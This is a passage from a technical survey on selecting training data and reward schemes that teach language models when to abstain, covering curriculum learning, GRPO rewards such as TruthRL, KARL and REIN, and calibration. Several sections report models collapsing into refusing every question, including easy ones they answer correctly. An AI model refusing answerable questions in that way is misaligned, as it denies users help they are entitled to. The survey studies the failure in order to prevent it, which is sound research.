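They then trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande, a dataset that asks the model to choose which of two words fills a blank. The table shows accuracy on WinoGrande and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a separate test of the same skill.

| Training set | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
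| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

A model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande did nearly as well on WinoGrande as one trained on the whole dataset, and better on the separate test. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the training set to the most ambiguous 17%, training failed and the model did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed this, and the model then beat one trained on a random 17% of WinoGrande. Accuracy fell again when they replaced too many.

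Many of the hardest examples had bad labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately flipped the labels of some examples and trained a simple detector to find them using only the confidence score. They then checked 50 WinoGrande examples that it flagged and 50 that it didn't. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%.

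A developer could try the same check on abstention data, but it would also flag some correct labels. If the target for the question about polar bears' skin is "I don't know", a model that confidently answers "white" may give that target a low probability throughout training. The check would then flag the label as wrong, even though the model should learn to decline the question. Variability measures how much the model changes during training, whereas a success rate near 0.5 reflects how much its answers vary at one moment.

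### When order matters

If easy examples help first and hard ones later, a developer could train on them in that order. Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors popularized this idea in 2009 as curriculum learning, by analogy with teaching people. A typical curriculum has a difficulty score for each example, an order, usually from easy to hard, and a schedule for how quickly to add examples.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to see when a curriculum helps. They tested 180 schedules with each of three orders: easy first, hard first, and a random order in which the training set still grew over time. On ordinary datasets with ample training, none of the orders gave a significant benefit. Many schedules beat the average run without a curriculum, but that advantage disappeared when the best schedule was compared with the best of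 an equal number of runs without one. A study that tries many curricula and reports the best one can easily mistake this selection effect for a benefit of the curriculum.

Easy-first training did help, while hard-first training did not, when training was very short (1,760 steps or fewer instead of 17,600) or when labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues created the noise by shuffling between 20% and 80% of the labels.

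Abstention training resembles both situations, since it is usually short and uses noisy labels near the boundary. But with 20% or 60% noise, the best schedules effectively never used the mislabelled examples. The benefit in those cases came from leaving examples out, and the order may have contributed nothing. A developer with unreliable labels might therefore do just as well by training only on clear-cut questions.

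### Training order in language models

Recent results for language models conflict. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, where the number of reasoning steps or characters sets the difficulty. With the same number of training updates, neither easy-first nor hard-first training consistently beat random order, in supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, Llama 3.2-1B solved 3% of the longest arithmetic problems before training, 27% after reinforcement learning in random order, and 28% after easy-first reinforcement learning. The problems had no wrong labels, so the study does not test the situation in which Wu and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

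*Ladders of Thought* (2026) reports the opposite for training on reasoning traces. Easy-first training beat random order, hard-first training did worst, and a schedule that adapted to the model's progress did best.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the effects of data selection and data order in pretraining. It shuffled the data that a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on them. This model did better than one trained on a random sample of the full set but worse than the one trained on the same data in curriculum order, so selection and order each contributed. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), reversing an easy-first order lowered the accuracy of a model with 31 million parameters.

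*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) is the study most relevant to abstention. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems, ordered by several measures of difficulty. One measure was p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. This is highest at p = 0.5, so sorting from high to low puts problems near a threshold of 0.5 first and clear-cut ones last.

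This order beat its reverse in 12 of 15 comparisons and random order in 13, by 2.3 points on average. That is evidence against starting with clear-cut questions, but not strong evidence, because each test had only 512 problems and differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Mistral-7B's five scores with clear-cut problems first are identical to its scores with problems sorted by p alone, which may be a copying error. Without Mistral, this order beat its reverse in 7 of 10 comparisons.

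Jia and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1-8B on equal thirds of the data. When they divided the problems by success rate, training on the middle third usually gave the best results. Every training target was a correct answer, so this doesn't show what would happen with refusals as targets.

They conclude that easy-first training makes models more cautious, which could increase over-refusal. But this conflicts with their own measurements. When training examples were sorted by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, easy-first training led to lower perplexity, which usually means a more confident model.

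### How much data GeoDe should keep

GeoDe's main results use the quarter of questions farthest from the probe's plane. An and colleagues also tried keeping more and fewer questions with Qwen3-8B. The table shows the reliability scores on SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and SimpleQA, which contains difficult factual ones. I estimated the number of questions from the dataset's size.

| Share kept | Questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
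|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest 6.25% | 4,900 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| Farthest 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| Farthest 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Farthest 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| Farthest 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Keeping 25% was best on every test set except SciQ, where 12.5% was best. An and colleagues explain that smaller sets contain too little data and larger ones bring back noisy questions near the plane. Having too little data seems to be the bigger problem. On TriviaQA, going from 25% to 6.25% lowered the score by 9.5 points, while going from 25% to 75% lowered it by only 2.2.

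The choice of 25% also affects GeoDe's lead over R-Tuning. On TriviaQA, that lead is 2.6 points at 25% but would be only 0.6 points at 50%.

This test can't show whether quantity or closeness to the boundary matters more, because each larger set also extends closer to the plane. The probe's labels are also less reliable near the plane, and because every model trained for three epochs, the model trained on the largest set took twelve times as many training steps as the one trained on the smallest. The low score at 6.25% could come from too few questions, too few steps or questions so extreme that the model learned little about where to stop answering. The share of refusals may also have differed between sets.

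An and colleagues could help separate these explanations by drawing 4,900 questions at random from the farthest quarter and training on those for the same number of steps as before. A score near 68 would suggest that the small set contained too few questions or gave too little training. A much higher score would suggest that the most extreme questions are poor training examples. To test for a reversal, they would also need to compare far and near questions at several fixed training-set sizes, with equally reliable labels.

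The budget theories predict that the farthest questions work best when the set is small and lose their advantage as it grows. They still worked best at 19,400 questions, the size of the quarters that An and colleagues compared. Splitting that set equally between answers and refusals would give 9,700 examples of each, far more than the one to ten per class in Hacohen and colleagues' low budgets. Abstention may be so complicated that 19,400 examples still count as few. Wrong labels near the plane seem a likelier explanation, because Sorscher and colleagues' pretrained vision model did well when trained on just 5,000 hard images from CIFAR-10, where the labels are mostly correct.

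### A schedule that moves inward

The proposal that both sides are right at different stages can be tested with a fixed set of questions and a fixed number of training steps. If it is correct, a model that starts with clear-cut questions and moves gradually towards the boundary should have a lower selective risk, at the same coverage, than one that sees the questions in random or reverse order.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the order would matter most if training is short or the labels are noisy. If the order matters because of noisy labels, training only on the clear-cut questions should work about as well as the schedule, and the schedule should help less once the developer has corrected the labels by repeated sampling. A good experiment would therefore include a clear-cut-only set and test each order with labels based on one sample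 and labels based on many.

Three details of the schedule could affect the result:

- Labels can go out of date during training, so the developer should measure success rates again before each stage.
- Later stages should keep some clear-cut questions. Swayamdipta and colleagues needed to replace only a tenth of their ambiguous examples, though the right share for abstention is unknown.
- The share of refusals should stay the same throughout. Otherwise, the last stage could change how readily the model abstains, and this could look like an effect of the order.

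No published study seems to have tested such a schedule for abstention. The nearest work uses reinforcement learning. The KARL method trains in two stages, and *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards a model for both correct answers and appropriate abstentions while gradually making the task harder. The task gets harder because the user reveals the question over more turns, not because the question is closer to the knowledge boundary. Qwen3-1.7B already answered and abstained well when the number of turns varied at random from the start, and the curriculum mainly made training more stable.

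## Reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers choose the examples

Most of the methods so far start from questions with fixed target replies. In reinforcement learning, the model instead answers each question itself, a grader gives every answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. How much a question affects the model depends on the rewards those answers get, so part of the choice between clear-cut and near-boundary examples happens automatically.

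### How a group of responses becomes a training signal

Most recent work of this kind on abstention uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model gives a group of G responses to each question, often eight, and each response gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of eight answers to the question about the 1956 Olympics are right, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

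The chance of getting a mixed group is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts and no abstentions, the chance of a mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers, is 99% for a question with a success rate of 0.5, 57% at 0.1 and 8% at 0.01. It is 15% for both the question about the capital of France (p = 0.98) and the one about Kalai's birthday (p = 0.02). The size of the update also varies among mixed groups. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), it is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right and 0.33 when one is.

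GRPO with this reward therefore resembles uncertainty sampling, except that the model has to answer every question before it is clear which ones contribute to training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case with 190 mathematics problems that a Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, leaving mostly the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

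A variant called DAPO strengthens the selection by discarding groups of responses that all receive the same reward and sampling responses to other questions instead. To avoid generating responses that would be discarded, *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) first predicts each question's success rate and keeps only questions with intermediate predictions.

### What changes when the model can abstain

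If a refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer, the model soon stops refusing, because only an answer can get a higher reward. Developers therefore usually give abstention a separate reward, and this changes which questions affect what the model learns.

Suppose the model abstains in a fifth of its responses to the birthday question and gets 2% of its attempts right. If abstaining gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, the chance of a mixed group rises from 15% to 86%. Most of these groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training on the question, which previously had little effect, now makes the model more likely to abstain.

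Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly a question pushes the model towards one of two kinds of reply. With the payoff rule from the start, and without the division by the standard deviation, the average push towards answering is proportional to

a(1 − a)(p − τ)

where a is the probability that the model abstains and p is its success rate when it does answer. The factor a(1 − a) is there because a group has to contain both answers and abstentions before it can favour either.

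A question exactly at the answer threshold therefore has no average effect on whether the model abstains. At τ = 0.5, the birthday question has nearly ten times the effect of a question with a success rate of 0.45, if the model abstains equally often on both. Questions near the boundary are still useful for teaching the model *which* answer to give, since their groups contain right and wrong answers to compare. The most useful questions for teaching it *whether* to answer have a clear-cut success rate, but the model still sometimes answers them and sometimes abstains.

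### TruthRL's three rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest reward scheme for abstention. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. By the payoff rule, this implies an answer threshold of 0.5.

They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it had to answer from memory.

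| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% | −21.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.4 |
| Relabelling (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 47% | −13.6 |
| GRPO, abstention scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.6 |
| GRPO, three rewards (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% | 10.5 |

The models trained with TruthRL and with relabelling declined to answer about equally often, but the TruthRL model gave 11 points more right answers and 13 points fewer wrong ones, so its advantage can't come from abstaining more often. The relabelled baseline had poor training data, though. Wei and colleagues replaced a reference answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. One lucky guess was enough to keep the reference answer, so this baseline trained the model to answer many questions that it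 almost never gets right.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. A reward of r implies a threshold of (1 + r)/2. These results are for CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which favours a threshold of 0.5. If a developer's threshold is above about 0.63, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 has the higher payoff. Developers can adjust the reward to change how readily the model answers.

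They describe abstention as penalised in any group that includes a right answer, which is slightly inaccurate. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the average reward is −0.625, so the abstention is above average and training reinforces it. The scheme discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is how it should behave if the threshold is 0.5.

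### When the model stops answering

The same rewards can also make a model abstain on everything. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with these rewards on Natural Questions. At a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. All the answers in each group then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing more. With larger batches, the model kept answering some questions, but its accuracy still dropped early in training.

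Only groups containing both abstentions and answers can affect abstention, and Gao and colleagues found that most of these contained no right answers. In such a group, abstaining always earns more than answering, so early training pushes the model towards abstention before it has had much chance to improve its answers. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

These groups come mainly from hard questions, where abstaining may well be the better reply, so they don't by themselves explain why a model would stop answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action*. They prove that a model with a separate adjustable setting for each question would end up close to Chow's rule. But real models use the same weights for all questions, so training them to abstain on hard questions also makes them less likely to answer easy ones. The danger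 arises when the average success rate is below τ, because answering every question would then lose points overall. Before training, Llama was right on about 41% of its attempts on Natural Questions, below the implied threshold of 0.5.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that its effect on the decision to abstain contains the same factor, a(1 − a), as the effect of the rewards. Both effects therefore shrink towards zero as the model approaches constant abstention.

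Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of attempts right. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three runs, so updates on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. The researchers designed the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. In their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model collapsed but started answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

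Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out the size of the penalty once a model abstains on nearly everything, because most groups then contain at most one answer. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone right answer gets +2.65. A developer who sets the penalty at 9 to get a threshold of 0.9 is then in effect training towards a threshold of 0.5. Discarding uniform groups, as DAPO does, doesn't prevent the collapse, because those groups already had no effect on the reward signal.

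Bottman and Oblomkov avoided the division when they varied the penalty for wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, started with a 70% success rate. By my calculation from their published ratios, the model stopped answering in both runs with a penalty of about 9 (τ = 0.9) and kept answering in the one run with a penalty of about 3 (τ = 0.75).

The second result is slightly better than the payoff rule predicts, since 70% is below 75%. Their explanation is that training makes the model better at the task but also makes it attempt the task less often, and the model keeps answering if it improves soon enough. They supported this in a logic task by comparing the normal reward with a random one that had the same average at the start but didn't rise as the model improved. They did not run that control for abstention.

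Starting ability made a large difference in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of a model that searches Wikipedia before it answers. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. With a refusal reward of 0.05, a model trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions and got none right, compared with 49% right when there was no refusal reward. In theory, a reward of 0.05 should favor refusing only when the success rate is below 5%, but an untrained search agent probably fails so often at first that refusing earns more reward than trying.

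The collapse did not happen when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching and reasoning successfully. Even with a refusal reward of 0.2, the fine-tuned model refused only 24% of the questions and answered 49% correctly.

Grading errors can have a similar effect because they make the success rate look lower than it is. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with simple rules instead of a language model, the model they were training declined about 96% of questions and got none of the rest right.

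### Treating one right answer as knowledge

KARL and REIN try to prevent needless abstention by checking whether any response in the group is right. KARL's rule is:

- If at least one response is right, each right answer earns 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no response is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the rule above and half use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simpler reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model, which weakens the abstention trap while the model improves its answers. In the second, all questions use the rule above.

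The first stage needs both kinds of reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the simpler one, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there were no abstentions to reinforce. When they skipped the first stage, the final model declined 50% of questions and got 36% right, whereas the full method declined 41% and got 43% right.

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend a similar order. In their logic task, the model could bluff for a small, certain reward or attempt a harder reply that earned a larger reward if it was valid. Three models trained first with a higher reward for valid attempts, then with a lower one, made the honest attempt on 78% to 82% of the test problems where bluffing was possible. Models trained with the lower reward for valid attempts from the start did so on 20% to 47%. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with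 a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as the success rate improves, but they did not test this.

#### KARL's implied threshold

KARL's rule doesn't state a threshold, but a simple case shows roughly where it lies. Suppose a group has eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Abstaining therefore pays only while

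(1 − p)⁷ > p

which is true for success rates below about 0.20. This is an illustration, not a measured property of the trained model. The implied threshold also changes as the model learns to abstain. If only three of the other seven responses attempt an answer, it rises to 0.32, and if only one does, it is 0.5.

The calculation predicts that KARL will answer more questions than TruthRL, getting more right and more wrong. Gao and colleagues found this on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

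| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits abstention | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Relabelling (R-Tuning) | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 6.4 |
| GRPO, reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 19.2 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

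KARL has the highest payoff in this table when τ is between about 0.35 and 0.60, and TruthRL's rewards are better above that range. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same dataset, KARL got 26.3% of the questions right and 24.2% wrong, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for TruthRL's rewards. At τ = 0.5, TruthRL's rewards therefore had a higher payoff with this model, even though the model trained on them declined 83% of the questions. Gao and colleagues' own reliability score gives the opposite ranking, 51.3 for KARL and 26.0 for TruthRL, because it heavily penalises frequent abstention.

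By the same reasoning, larger groups should lead to fewer abstentions, because the implied threshold falls from 0.32 with four responses per group to 0.20 with eight and 0.13 with sixteen. Gao and colleagues' models declined 57% of questions with groups of four and 41% with groups of eight, which fits the prediction, but the rate didn't fall further with groups of sixteen (42%).

#### REIN's reward

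REIN applies a similar rule to groups of 16. If any final answer is right, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention −1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0 either way. Huang and colleagues multiply this reward by 4 and add a separate reward for right answers with a weight of 8. If that reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, a right answer earns 12 in total, and abstaining pays only when

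2(1 − p)¹⁵ − 1 > 3p

This puts the implied threshold at about 0.04, again assuming that every other response attempts an answer, and leaving out REIN's rewards for format and for judging its own reasoning. REIN therefore suits uses where a wrong answer does little harm.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the abstention reward with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, keeping the starting model and other settings the same. Adding the reward to ordinary GRPO reduced wrong answers from 15.2% to about 9.2% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced errors.

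They also checked the full method's abstentions against 64 new sampled answers per question. On GSM8K, 83% of the questions the model declined had no correct answer among the samples, and the model declined 71% of all questions with no correct sample. On the harder MATH benchmark, which the model had not been trained on, the figures were 78% and 66%. It declined 3% of the easiest MATH problems and 32% of the hardest, so it had learned something more specific than a general tendency to abstain.

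Such rules bring back some of the label noise of supervised training, because the same question may produce a right answer in one group and none in the next. Repetition averages out some of this noise, but it can't remove the low threshold the rule implies.

### Changing the reward from question to question

*TIAR* keeps TruthRL's three rewards but then adjusts the advantage of each abstention. It first estimates the success rate from the group's own attempts,

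p̂ = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. If one attempt is right, three are wrong and the other four responses abstain, p̂ is 0.25 and each abstention gets an extra 0.5. If three are right and one is wrong, each abstention loses 0.5.

TIAR has a threshold of 0.5, although the paper presents it as an improvement on a fixed threshold of 0.5, which the paper says treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR's adjustment is positive when p̂ is below 0.5, negative when it is above and zero at 0.5. TIAR does make the signal grow faster with distance from the boundary. In effect, this gives clear-cut questions more influence over when the model abstains.

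TIAR's developers first tried changing the reward instead of the advantage. On hard questions, a higher reward for abstaining raised the group average, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers. Compared with TruthRL's rewards, this change lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points and raised F1 for abstention, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.15. TIAR instead adjusts the advantage after it is computed, which leaves the credit for right answers unchanged.

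There is little evidence for the final version. It had a higher abstention F1 than TruthRL's rewards on 17 of the 31 AbstentionBench datasets, and chance alone would give at least 17 wins about 36% of the time. Each result comes from one training run. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 of its normal size made both accuracy and F1 collapse, but removing it did not, which suggests that runs vary a lot. The adjustment is also largest in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training for longer than the 20 steps in the published comparison with TruthRL might make the abstention trap worse.

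Zhang and colleagues had a similar idea for their search agent. They measured the model's success rate p on each question before the abstention training and set the reward for refusing to 1 − p^γ. A lower γ encourages the model to try. With γ = 0.2 and a floor of 0.05 on p, refusing would earn about 0.45 on the birthday question, 0.13 on the Olympics question and almost nothing on the question about France. By the payoff rule, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above about 0.25. A second term lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected across a batch of questions, which directly counters collapse.

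The table shows results for the model that had already learned from the stronger model's examples, averaged over three datasets.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Depends on the question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The variable reward gave 4.1 points more right answers than the fixed one with almost the same share of wrong answers, so it is the better choice at any threshold below about 0.87. It also prevented collapse when training started from scratch, and the model answered 46% of questions correctly and refused 25%. Zhang and colleagues don't separate the effect of the question-by-question reward from that of the correction for excessive refusals.

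### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also let the model answer every question and train it to report how confident it is. In An and Xu's *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), the model gives ten answers to each question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. A separate model groups the answers by meaning, as when computing semantic entropy. A "sure" label earns a reward if the answer's group has at least five answers, and an "unsure" label earns one if the group is smaller. Right answers earn a further reward.

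This scheme treats each answer separately. If six answers name one town and four name others, the model should be sure of the six and unsure of the four. But the reward for the label depends on agreement, so a model that consistently repeats a misconception, like the one about polar bears' skin, earns the reward for "sure" every time. The extra reward for right answers can't correct this if the model never answers correctly.

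An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel and used the same reliability score as GeoDe. Their method scored lower than R-Tuning on ParaRel itself (74.3 against 79.0), but much higher on TriviaQA (70.8 against 49.5) and Natural Questions (61.3 against 43.5). GRPO with one entropy score for the whole question, a closer comparison, scored 65.0 on TriviaQA and 49.5 on Natural Questions. Judging each answer separately therefore seems to help the behaviour carry over to new questions.

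Che and colleagues recommend a numerical confidence report because it avoids the collapse. The model always answers, and the developer applies the threshold τ only after training, by withholding answers with low reported confidence. The training reward for an answer with reported confidence c is

α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term rewards accurate confidence. Used alone, it would have a perverse effect on hard questions, because a model that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% scores better than one that is right 40% of the time and reports 40%. Setting α above 1 makes getting more answers right worthwhile at every success rate.

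In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69% on the kind of mixture that had made the other version collapse. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so they haven't shown that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

### What the developer still has to choose

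Labels in a fixed training set go out of date as the model changes, and reinforcement learning does solve this problem. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that this matters. Llama scored 6.8 on CRAG (right minus wrong) after training on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, 28.0 at best when the set was refreshed between rounds, and 37.2 with GRPO. The GRPO score fell to 32.7 when they added a bonus for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times before training. The first comparison also involves different training algorithms, so fresher responses may not explain all of the gain.

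In these methods, the reward sets the threshold between declining and answering. TruthRL and TIAR treat a question with a success rate of 0.3 as one to decline, while KARL usually treats it as one to answer and REIN almost always does. A developer who picks one of these methods for its automatic example selection also picks its threshold, which for KARL and REIN depends on the group size.

The developer still chooses the questions. Gao and colleagues trained KARL on three sets of questions with different average success rates and tested each resulting model on Natural Questions.

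| Training questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate about 40% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| About 10% | 43.0% | 18.4% | 38.6% |
| About 90% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

Training on the easy set taught the model almost nothing about abstaining, because almost every group of answers included a right one. The hard set worked about as well as the ordinary mixture. The model kept its accuracy, so the hard set must have included some questions the model could answer at least occasionally.

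Adding unanswerable questions was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues made them 30% of the training set for their search agent, without any special reward for refusing. The model trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while the model that had first learned from the stronger model's examples refused only 2%. The results differed because the two models already behaved differently before this training.

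None of these experiments compares questions close to the threshold with clear-cut ones under the same reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's formula implies that, with TruthRL's rewards, training only on questions with success rates near 0.5 should improve the model's answers but teach it little about when to abstain. Training on both kinds of clear-cut question should teach it when to abstain but do little to improve its answers. Even that effect should last only until the model consistently answers one kind and declines the other, because the responses in each group then all earn the same reward and provide no training signal.

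## How example selection affects calibration near the boundary

The average loss from a wrong decision to answer or abstain is only |p − τ|, so a developer who cares only about these decisions should address confident errors, such as the one about polar bears' skin, before working on the Olympics question.

But people who use a model often also want to know how likely its answer is to be right. A plain answer is nearly all they need for the capital of France, but for the Olympics question, neither a plain answer nor "I don't know" shows that the model is right half the time. Some ways of selecting training examples lead to sound decisions about whether to answer but badly distort the model's confidence on questions like this one.

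### Decisions and confidence

Suppose a model states a confidence c with every answer, and each user relies on the answer only if c is above their own threshold τ. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average payoff is

∫₀ᶜ (p − τ) dτ = pc − c²/2

This is highest when c = p, and any other confidence lowers it by (p − c)²/2. That loss is half what the same error adds to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that, more generally, scores that reward honest confidence are mixtures of payoffs at different thresholds.

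Answering as if certain (c = 1) loses 0.0002 on the France question but 0.125 on the Olympics question. Treating the Olympics question as hopeless (c = 0) also loses 0.125. An accurate confidence therefore helps most when the success rate is intermediate. Individual confident errors still lose more, for example 0.46 for a confidence of 0.98 in a made-up birthday.

The right standard depends on the product. If errors are equally serious for every user, only the model's decisions to answer or abstain matter. If a pub quiz team and a pharmacist use the same model, its confidence must also be accurate in the middle of the range.

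Recent models differ a lot in the confidence they state. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, stated confidences across the whole range. The worst-calibrated, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly always stated either about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, or 80% to 100%.

### Which questions reveal the confidence curve

Statisticians have worked out which observations best reveal a curve of this kind, mainly for experiments that test how the chance of a response rises with the dose of a drug or poison. Applied to abstention, the usual model is

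log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

where x is some signal in the model's activations, such as the signed distance from a probe's plane. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The location of the curve is the point where p crosses 0.5, and the slope b sets how quickly p rises from near 0 to near 1. The location alone is enough for decisions at τ = 0.5, but accurate confidence needs the slope too. If the learned slope is too steep, the model is overconfident about questions it probably knows and too pessimistic about ones it probably doesn't.

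Each label is one sampled answer, graded right or wrong. As in the analysis of uncertainty sampling, the label's information about the curve's location is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. Its information about the slope is p(1 − p)z², where z is the log-odds of p. The slope information is zero at p = 0.5 because curves of any slope through that point fit the label equally well.

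A D-optimal design minimizes the joint uncertainty about both quantities by maximizing the determinant of the information matrix. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, show that the D-optimal design for this curve puts half of the labels at p = 0.176 and half at p = 0.824. The table compares other pairs of success rates, also with half of the labels at each. The last column is calculated from their definition of efficiency, under which a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many labels as the D-optimal design.

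| Success rates | Information about location | Information about slope | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.250 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.010 | 22% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.151 | 79% |
| 0.176 and 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.345 | 100% |
| 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.074 | 0.439 | 80% |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.297 | 34% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 3% |

Questions very close to the boundary do worse by this measure than clear-cut ones with success rates of 0.02 and 0.98. Questions with success rates even closer to 0 or 1 are almost useless. Atkinson and Woods suggest success rates between 0.15 and 0.85 as a general guide, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) sums up the two-point design as "bracket the steep part of the curve." *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* warns about methods that choose each new observation close to the current estimate of the target.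 If all the observations end up there, no method can estimate the slope accurately.

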